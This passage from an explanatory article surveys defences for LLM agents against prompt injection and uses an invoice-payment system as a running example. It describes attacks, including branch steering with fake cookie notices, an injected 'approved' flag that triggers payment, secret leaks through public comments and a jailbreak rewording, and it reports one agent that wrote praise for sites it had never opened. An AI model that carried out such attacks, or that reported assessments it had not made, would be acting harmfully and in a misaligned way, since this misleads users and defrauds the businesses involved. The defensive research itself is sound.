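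Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions would solve it for all the data the system might find. A CaMeL program can include branches for possibilities planned for in advance, but it can't add a step to handle an unexpected one. On AssetOpsBench, a subagent that lacked data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program continued unchanged.

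A completed task may also be less useful than it appears. In one multi-CaMeL run on the website task, the privileged model wrote praise for both sites into its program before the system had opened either one. Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as a success because the attack failed and the messages were sent, but the two recipients got feedback on pages that no model had assessed.

### When the attacker only needs a branch

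In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and called the result CaMeL-NOVA. They also identified branch steering, an attack that works without breaking control-flow integrity. The attacker manipulates what the system observes so that it takes a harmful path already in its plan. For example, these agents' plans often include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo, so an attacker has many more paths to choose from.

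The attack would work on the invoice system too. With multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's program might look like this:

```
report = document_reader(
    message   = "Extract the details of the attached invoice",
    variables = { "file": attachment })

if report.approved:
    payment_agent(
        message   = "Pay this invoice",
        variables = { "details": report })
else:
    ask_manager(report)
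```

The "approved" attack still succeeds against this program. No message contains the vendor's text, and the program included the payment from the start. The system keeps its control-flow integrity, but the vendor is paid without a manager's approval. The attacker in the job-applicant example needed an action that the user never requested, whereas the user of an invoice system has requested payments, so an attacker only needs to influence their timing, size or recipient.

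*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary agent with CaMeL-NOVA on 74 configurations of such attacks that both could run. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against the ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, a difference of two attacks. Some of the attacks left the intended branch in place and changed a value within it, such as a destination. CaMeL-NOVA runs without CaMeL's security policies, so the result shows that a fixed plan alone does little against these attacks. The tests used single agents that operate a computer, so the rates don't carry over to an orchestrator.

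The COBRA defence attaches limits to each branch before the system sees any untrusted data. The limits specify which sites the branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send, and separate software checks every outgoing request against them. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in its full benchmark and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 ordinary runs. However, a language model writes the limits. When the researchers compared 30 sets of limits with their own, one was too strict and another allowed an operation the user had not authorised.

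COBRA's checks also can't determine whether a branch condition is true, or count repeated requests that are individually allowed. If the user's permission depends on a condition that only untrusted data can establish, the planner is supposed to ask the user before it starts. For an instruction like "pay it if it's approved", the planner should ask who has the authority to approve.

### A payment policy for the invoice system

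Policies matter more here than separating instructions from data. Costa and colleagues found the same with FIDES, Microsoft's system for information-flow control. It stopped every injection in AgentDojo with suitable policies enabled, but when the policy checks were off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner they tested.

The invoice company could start by turning its separate approval record into a policy that the payment tool accepts only approvals whose provenance traces back to the approval step.

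A broader rule against untrusted data in payments would block every invoice, as one of SEAgent's policies would. The company can avoid this by taking the amount and bank account from its own purchase orders and vendor list, and using the invoice only to identify which order to pay. A dishonest vendor could still bill for goods that never arrived, but could not raise the price or redirect the money. The payment tool would also need to mark each order as paid, since checking each payment separately would not catch a duplicate.

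Some researchers aim for noninterference, a stronger property than control-flow integrity. A system has this property if changing the untrusted data doesn't affect the system's visible actions or how likely each one is. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a version of it holds for every program in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In their version, untrusted data can still affect whether a program finishes.

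Noninterference prevents branch steering, but a strict version would also stop the company from paying invoices, because a payment has to depend on the untrusted invoice. LLMbda therefore has an explicit command that declares an untrusted value trusted. In the invoice system, the program could use this command when a manager approves a payment, and an auditor could search the code for every other use.

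On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an LLMbda agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its policies turned on. The reported drops in task completion for multi-CaMeL all come from runs without policies, so a company that added the policies it needs for payments should expect a larger drop.

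### Limits on what agents can delegate

Other defences control the authority that an orchestrator hands to its subagents. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), every agent holds a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may carry, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. An agent can pass on part of its grant but never more than it has:

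```
data(child)         ⊆ data(parent)
operations(child)   ⊆ operations(parent)
destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
depth(child)        < depth(parent)
```

Depth is the number of further times an agent can delegate. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so a subagent can't continue a payment after the user has stopped the task. Code outside the models checks each action.

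In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in multi-turn workflows, secret data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. All 45 ordinary runs finished with DelegateGuard in place. In all nine leaks, the agent posted the secret in a public code-review comment, where it had permission to write.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. A monitor that ignores the content and amount of data can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret if both have the same author, purpose, labels and destination, so it must allow both or block both. The payment reference in the invoice system is a similar channel. The company could close it by having code generate the reference from the invoice number.

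The protection also depends on the original grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of 45 attacks got through.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful requests that an orchestrator splits into innocent-looking pieces. One agent might read a password file, another rewrite the contents and a third email them. SafeFlow labels the request and its data, carries the labels from agent to agent, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by about four or five percentage points.

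A language model assigns many of SafeFlow's labels by interpreting text, so an attacker may be able to influence them. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests with a known jailbreak method, the success rate rose to 32.3%. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) argues for labelling data by its source instead of its content, because paraphrasing a document doesn't change its source. CaMeL's interpreter labels data this way.

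### Shared state lies outside the proof

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers trees of agents that communicate only through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave other arrangements for later work, including agents that have several parents, message one another directly or share state. An agent that remembers earlier conversations also needs care, because its history may contain untrusted data that would reach the privileged model with the next instruction.

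The invoice system's agents form a tree, but they also share state, so a vendor's sentence in the saved history could reach the orchestrator's model without passing through the channels that multi-CaMeL protects. To benefit from the design, the company would have to store a label with every field and history entry, and give the privileged models only entries from trusted sources.
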